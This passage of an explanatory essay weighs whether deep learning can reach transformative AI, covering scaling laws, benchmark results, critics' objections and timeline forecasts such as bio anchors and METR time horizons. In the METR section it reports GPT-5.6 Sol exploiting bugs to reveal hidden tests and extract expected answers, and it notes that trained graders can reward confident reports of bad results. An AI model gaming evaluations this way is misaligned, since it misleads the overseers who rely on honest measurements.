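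Other models show the same irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

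Some of these failures come from small or narrow experiments. In one set of models, scores on the BoolQ reading test seemed unrelated to loss, but a trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions more reliable. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the network's size or design changes.

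Loss is therefore a useful guide for comparing models that one company trained on the same text, but a poor one for comparing models from different companies. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is loss expressed as e^L (about 7.2 for Chinchilla), so the same caution applies to it.

### What training on reasoning added

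Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear test of this method in January 2025. It further trained a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, with rules that checked the answer and its format. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%.

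Developers could now also improve a model by using more compute for reinforcement learning or by letting it reason for longer. Neither required a larger network or more text from the internet, so progress no longer depended only on the slow decline in pretraining loss.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured what training after pretraining adds across thousands of models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times what Chinchilla used, that score was 83% on a test of following precise instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test.

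Pretrained models scored close to the best finished models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, while later training does much more to improve its ability to use that knowledge in long calculations or to do what a user asks.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted their estimates to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the relationship between compute and the best scores stayed almost the same. In mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising with newer models. Part of this rise may come from compute used for reinforcement learning or for larger models whose answers smaller ones learn from, neither of which their measure counts.

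### Growth in compute and efficiency

Deep learning has improved quickly because developers have used more compute every year and found ways to use it more efficiently. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Hoffmann and colleagues made Chinchilla more efficient than Gopher by changing the number of weights and training tokens, without inventing a new kind of network. By the corrected formula, a developer who kept to Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have needed 2.2 trillion weights and nearly seven times as much compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

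Estimates of the growth in efficiency range from threefold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues use, to tenfold. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer can do twelve times as much each year as the year before. A hundredfold increase, the step from one row of the table above to the next, would then take less than two years.

This multiplication is rough, partly because some efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long unless the supply of chips, electricity and money rises similarly, or developers spend a larger share of what they have on training. Still, combined growth of twelvefold a year explains how the same basic method could produce such different results within a few years.

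### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

A model that had only memorised its training text should do badly on problems unlike anything in it. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designs its ARC-AGI tests with this in mind. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-2 as a test of passive fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to adapt as it plays an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or the goal.

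FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later score | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026) | The later figure is OpenAI's own |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | On ARC Prize's standard harness |
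| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | The later score is on a corrected set of problems |

Competition results are further evidence of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the benchmark's private puzzles in that year's competition. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The winning programs are open source and can run without an internet connection, so these results don't depend on a company's account of its own model.

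The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Testing on the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

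TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold rise. TNW also notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with its extra reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. Much of its trouble on the standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing track of its earlier work rather than from an inability to understand the games.

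The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the score of about 5% was on the original 50 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the later score as 98%. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a model can't get credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections can't account for most of it, because a model that scored 5% would have failed most of the problems without errors, even if every removed or corrected problem had been unanswerable.

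### What the tests show about generality

These results are strong evidence against the idea that deep learning can only repeat patterns from its training text. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the mechanics of each game, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to track them. In 2016, many people would have expected this kind of symbolic reasoning to require a hand-built component. The same general model also did the mathematics, which supports the view that a few methods can cover many intellectual functions.

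But both tests consist of self-contained problems that a program can grade, and AI has advanced fastest on problems of this kind. Mistakes are less serious in a game than on a building site, where they might kill someone. The tests also don't require a system to choose which problem is worth solving, persuade colleagues, or keep learning in the same job for years. Sceptics of deep learning think some of these abilities will need a different approach.

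High scores also don't guarantee a more useful model. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up, according to Faisal. Yet thezvi, who reviews new models, thought it had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and still mostly used a rival model, Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but once a model scores 100%, the test can't measure any further improvement.

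## Arguments that deep learning will fall short

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered a question about AGI, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve it. The question covered only the scaling of current approaches, which is narrower than whether deep learning can reach AGI.

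### The question in the AAAI survey

Scaling up an approach means using the same method with more computing power, more data and larger networks. Someone who expected AGI to come from neural networks with one important addition, such as a way to keep learning after training, could therefore have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction. A network with such an addition would still be a variant of deep learning. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question even more narrowly, as one about large language models.

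AGI is also a different goal from TAI, because AI that automated most research could transform the world even if it were still worse than people at comforting a patient or repairing a roof.

Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, reports 475 respondents. About 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% figure may therefore be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents also answered before most of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath scores.

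The survey is weak evidence about what variants of deep learning can do, and the reasons for doubt matter more than how many researchers have doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses identified in the AAAI report, including in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

### The supply of text

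A person who heard and read 20,000 words a day would take in about 150 million words by age 20. The language model Chinchilla trained on roughly 7,000 times as many. If networks need this much text to learn what people know, developers may run out of good text before networks get there. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the loss that comes from limited text requires 6.7 times as much text, and a larger network can't make up for the shortage.

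In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, said that language models can keep improving with more computing power only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because such systems can always get more data by acting. This would repeat a pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to methods that make better use of computing power.

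The comparison with a 20-year-old leaves out everything people see and touch, and whatever evolution has built into their brains. It also counts only the slow learning that changes a network's weights. Once trained, a network can pick up new rules from a few examples in its input, or by trial and error, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's games.

Developers can also train on something other than existing text, as DeepSeek did when it improved a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning alone. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. That is a good reason to be cautious about simulated data in biology or business, but it is a weak objection in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. So far, the limited supply of text has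 changed what developers train on but has not stopped progress.

### Learning on the job

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. The model can use the text that fits in its context window, the amount it can take into account at one time, but it starts the next conversation with the same weights. Users can save notes for it, but notes are a poor substitute for the skill a new employee builds up over six months.

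In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel calls this a "huge bottleneck". He spent perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the Dwarkesh Podcast. He concluded that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get ordinary, humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are too stodgy. He therefore rejects the claim that today's systems would change the economy more than the internet did even if AI progress stopped.

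Sutton raises a more fundamental objection. He thinks that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it doesn't adjust when events turn out differently. He also argues that a system needs a goal to learn from experience, because without one, no result is better than another. Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives models goals, such as solving a mathematics problem, and that models often try another method when the first one fails. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves.

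Other critics think deep learning can overcome the problem but not quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, and called the remaining problems "tractable" but "still difficult".

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests learning from experience by comparing how much agents complete in two trials:

| Model | First trial | Second trial | Rise in cost |
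|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 129% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 25% |

All three models did better in the second trial. Users can't change the weights of these models, so any benefit from experience had to come through notes or other text. But Claude Sonnet 5, which improved most, also used more than twice as many tokens in the second trial, and some of its gain may have come from those extra tokens. On the hardest of the five levels, Claude Opus 5 improved only from 20% to 23%.

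Developers could go beyond notes in several ways. Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* summarises two of Patel's suggestions. A model could learn to call a training program as a tool to update its own weights when a problem is too large for its context window. Or developers could find a way to carry information from one context window to the next, so that a model gets better at learning over long periods. A company could also retrain a model every few months on records of its work, which would pass everything one copy had learned to all the others.

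A network that trains continually tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, a version of ordinary network training that keeps resetting a few little-used units. His new company, Oak Lab, wants to build a continually learning system with a trillion parameters. Such a system would still be a variant of deep learning by the test of replacing its trained weights with random numbers, so Sutton is a critic of language models but not of deep learning as a whole.

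In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected AI companies to announce some form of continual learning within a year, but thought that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also said on the podcast that language models would probably reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton describes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is less worried about the continual learning bottleneck. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he reports that once he works out how to make AI do a task, the problem is solved for good.

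### Generalisation and models of the world

A network can do well on problems like those in its training data and fail on others that look only slightly different to a person. Some critics think this happens because networks learn correlations and lack a model of the world, an internal representation they could use to predict the results of actions they have never seen. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has helped build such networks, said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

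Several well-known critics have made claims that can be checked against later systems. In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. That same year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and needed to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols. Deep learning has advanced a great deal since then, although his supporters could point out that today's models often write and run programs, which manipulate symbols.

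François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could learn something new, as distinct from using skills it had already practised. He doubted that larger language models would solve them. Models now solve nearly all of them, but the large gains came after developers added training on reasoning, so his doubts about pretraining alone have held up fairly well.

Other criticisms still stand. Marcus has long complained that models state falsehoods with confidence and fail unpredictably, and they still do. LeCun's broader claim, that a system can't learn to act competently in the physical world from text alone, also remains plausible. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI, chaired by the computer scientist Alan Mackworth, argues that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they expect readers to share. It adds that watching video doesn't teach a system how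 to act, whereas a robot can test cause and effect by trying things. Yet the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots that match people. LeCun's preferred alternative also uses neural networks, trained to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, so its success would be a success for a variant of deep learning.

*OS-Omni* (2026) measures how well skills carry over, using 300 computer tasks, most of them on six different platforms. People completed 72.6% to 83.3% of the tasks, depending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 41.7% on its worst platform and 85.4% on its best. Poor generalisation would produce this kind of unevenness, though some platforms may be harder for an agent to control. The model's average was 68.5%, less than nine points below the human average of 77.3%.

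These results don't support the claim that networks fail whenever they meet something new, and the ARC-AGI-3 results contradict it for small worlds with fixed rules. It is much less clear how well networks handle new situations in a hospital or on a building site, where nobody can list the rules.

### Long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because one uncorrected error may spoil the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a written guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover the employee's details from an old report, and change the claim when a new message arrives.

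In June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the new benchmark's tasks in full. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Models also did worse on the new benchmark's longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and all of them failed every longer task.

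The agents struggled mainly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Clicking and coding were lesser difficulties. The agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. One agent noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Allowing more steps did not solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 did about as well with 150 steps as with 500.

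Newer systems do better, as the results that Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* collects show:

| System | Tasks completed in full | Average partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
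| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

An August revision changed the benchmark's tasks and grading, so the later rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Even without the Fable result, the best full-completion rate rose by about 11 points within a few months.

The gap between the two scores suggests that full completion could eventually rise quickly. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. If passing one checkpoint didn't affect the chance of passing the others, an agent that passed 97.5% of checkpoints would complete about half of the tasks, and one that passed 99% would complete about three quarters.

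Completed tasks are also getting cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular, another co-author of the benchmark, reports that its Sai agent completes 28% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. A person earning $40 an hour would cost $64 for 1.6 hours. But an employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts failed, and that could cost more than the agent.

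Other tests from 2026 show similar weaknesses. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 subgoals as well as on final outcomes. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, and common errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal. *CLASHarness* (2026) examines conflicts between computer-using agents. GPT-6 Astra did best but fully passed only 28.7% of the tests, with an average score of 66.8%. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 only a little, raising its pass rate from 23.5% at the low setting to 25.2% at the high one.

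People are unreliable too. They failed almost a quarter of the tasks in *OS-Omni*. Organisations cope by having colleagues review important work, and a second agent could do some of this. That would help less if both agents made the same mistakes, which is likely if they share a model.

### Work that is hard to grade

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade many attempts quickly and correctly. A program can test computer code but can't judge whether a diplomat made a wise concession. Other work can't easily be repeated or graded quickly. A company can't open the same factory eight times, wait five years, and then reinforce what the managers did in the best two cases.

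Patel makes a related argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies buy practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But the preparation could still be useful in the first case, because practice in thousands of environments might teach a model to learn quickly in a new one. If it doesn't, developers will need new environments for each kind of work.

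*OSWorld 2.0* illustrates how much work that involves. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests, two people completed the task, and several AI models attempted it to expose mistakes in the grading. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. In the finished benchmark, programs award nearly 90% of the points, and a language model judges the rest against lists of yes-or-no questions.

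Much routine office work can therefore be graded, though at some expense. The objection is stronger for work without a definite final result. Such work is hard to grade, so it is hard to train for and researchers have few good tests of it. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that they had improved, which suggests that training can improve judgement as well as the ability to solve gradable problems. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and AI research gives clearer feedback than politics or management.

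Developers can also train a model to do the grading. Dong's graders are language models checked against people's judgements, and his benchmark draws on more than 67,000 human annotations. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so a grader may be useful even if it couldn't do the task well itself. The danger is that training then rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including a confident report of a bad result.

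### Which objections would block transformative AI

No one has yet shown that any of the five objections rules out TAI, but strong forms of some could. The table gives the condition under which each objection would rule out variants of deep learning becoming transformative.

| Objection | It would block TAI if | More likely effect | A variant that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited text | Practice and other new data could not replace text | Delay | Networks that learn from fewer examples |
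| No learning after training | Notes and retraining were not enough, and no network could learn continually without forgetting | Delay | Networks that keep updating their weights |
| Poor generalisation | Skills did not carry over to new science or the physical world | Uncertain | Networks that learn a model of the world by acting in it |
| Unreliability over long tasks | Completion rates levelled off far below what employers need | Delay | Agents with better memory that check and repair their work |
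| Work that is hard to grade | Skills from gradable tasks did not carry over to other work | AI remains narrow for longer | Better graders, or learning from real outcomes |

Poor generalisation is the most serious of these objections, because the one about grading largely depends on it. If skills carry over, training on mathematics, code and office tasks will also make models better at work that nobody can grade. If they don't, AI might stay excellent at gradable tasks and mediocre at others, and the tasks that still need people would limit growth.

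Whether poor generalisation would rule out TAI depends on the definition. It would probably keep world growth below Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30% a year, but it might not prevent AI from automating AI research, since programs can grade much of that work. The resulting systems might then find a way to generalise better. Poor generalisation would therefore block TAI permanently only if neither human researchers nor a very large number of artificial ones could solve it.

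## How the arrival date is estimated

Most forecasts of TAI start from a measurable quantity, such as computing power or the length of task AI can complete, and project it forward to a level the forecaster thinks would be enough. Others collect the guesses of many people. The dates run from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different events. Forecasters usually give a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

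### Biological anchors

Nobody in 2020 knew how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra estimated it by comparison with the human brain and with the processes that produce one. Her main comparisons, which she called anchors, give very different answers:

| Anchor | What the training is compared with | Rough training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything a brain computes in its first 30 years or so | 10²⁴ |
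| Neural network | Training a network about as powerful as a brain | 10²⁹ to 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' brains computed while evolution produced ours | More than 10⁴⁰ |

The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, multiplied by a billion seconds. OpenAI had already used about a third as much computation to train GPT-3, which was far from transformative, so Cotra gave this anchor little weight.

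Most of the weight went to the neural network anchor. Suppose a transformative model performs 10¹⁶ operations for every second of its thinking and needs 22 trillion training examples, the report's median. If each example lasts one second, training takes

10¹⁶ × 1 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Predicting the next word is an example of this short kind. But a model learning to plan a project might have to work for an hour before the result could be scored. Training would then take 3,600 times as much compute, or 8 × 10³² FLOP. With examples that lasted a year, it would take about 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

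Cotra then projected three trends: how much a developer would spend on one training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Cotra combined these with the weighted anchors to estimate the probability of TAI by a given year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report's estimates were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050.

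In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so mainly because she had lowered her threshold for "transformative". If AI only had to automate most machine-learning research, it could probably be trained on short examples, which takes much less compute. Her earlier estimate had also assumed a price for computing that was nearly ten times too high.

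Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found it odd that, in these numbers, the chance that TAI has arrived rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing too fast to be sustained for long, so if that growth ended without producing TAI, the chance of it arriving in each later year would be lower. One reader accepted this but pointed out that such a sharp drop makes sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come around 2040.

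In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient a year. Epoch AI's figures show a rise of 200% a year. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute, which counts both more computing and better use of it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

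Cotra admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. She relied mostly on a paper about image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That is a 68% improvement a year, already more than twice the rate she used. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress on a transformative model. Alexander attributes the rest of the gap to the image test being easy, since he says efficiency improves fastest on hard tasks.

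Such a large difference in growth rates changes the forecast by many years. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold every year, and less than ten if it grows 10.7-fold. Davidson's later version of the model had given a median of 2043, but the date moved to 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch's figures.

The correction improves the projection but doesn't test the anchors. Nobody knows yet how much compute TAI needs, and how much that uncertainty affects the arrival date depends on how long the current growth lasts. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the model assumes, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year closes the extra gap in three years. If investors lose patience first and growth drops to 40% a year, closing the gap takes about 20 years.

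### METR's time horizons

METR's method measures what AI systems can already do and doesn't require an estimate of the brain. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another person eight counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

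p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for eight hours.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
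| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

An increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster trend since 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are closer to four months.

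METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter and was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the same model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, k is 1 and the formula becomes p = h/(h + t). The model would then succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks but only 9% of tasks that take a working month. It would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. These rates are averages over different kinds of tasks. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

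### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The dates below start from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, and assume the trend continues unchanged.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One working month, 80% success | 22 months (January 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |
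| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

Such extrapolations have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

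She also cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. Part of the reason, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), is that only 5 of its 31 long tasks have measured human completion times, while the rest have estimates.

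The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time that includes the easier range will overstate how fast AI was improving. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the unevenness affects estimates of the past trend more than the interpretation of recent scores.

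Cheating by the models being tested adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

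In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

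### From software tasks to ordinary work

Even a reliable one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do an employee's job for a month. METR gives its human testers little background, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

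In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI on the work their own staff give to AI. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's scale from general capability scores would give about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap may come from the difference between an expert's time and a newcomer's, which METR's researchers thought could be as much as tenfold.

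Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict. At 80% success, he finds only slow growth at OpenAI between June and October 2026. The company's figures for longer tasks look different. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports these shares of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
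|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls with task length as in the formula with k = 1, the 50% horizon roughly tripled in those seven months, doubling every four to five months. This rate also assumes that OpenAI's staff gave AI similar work in both months. On these figures, AI is improving at long research tasks about as quickly as METR's trend implies, but from a much lower level, and it is still too unreliable to do many short ones unsupervised. An employer who has to check all of its work gains far less than the 50% horizon suggests.

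### Scenario models

Some forecasters combine these trends with the feedback from automated AI research. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year.

Their forecasts start with an automated coder, an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. They estimate how long a time horizon it would need and when AI will reach that horizon. They then estimate how much the coder would speed up research, allowing for the computing power that experiments use. Astral Codex Ten reports their guess that serious self-improvement could begin at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, but notes that METR's scale doesn't translate perfectly into real work.

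The estimated date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, then after ten doublings, or 40 months, AI could do tasks that take a person eight working years. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the one before, ten doublings take only 26 months. One reason to expect later doublings to be quicker is that a person who can manage a two-month project may need few new skills to manage a four-month one. However, METR found that an exponential trend, in which the doubling time is constant, fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a trend in which the doubling time shrinks.

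In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead revised their estimates of when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030, both about a year and a half earlier than their estimates from a few months before. They had also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would happen in March 2028.

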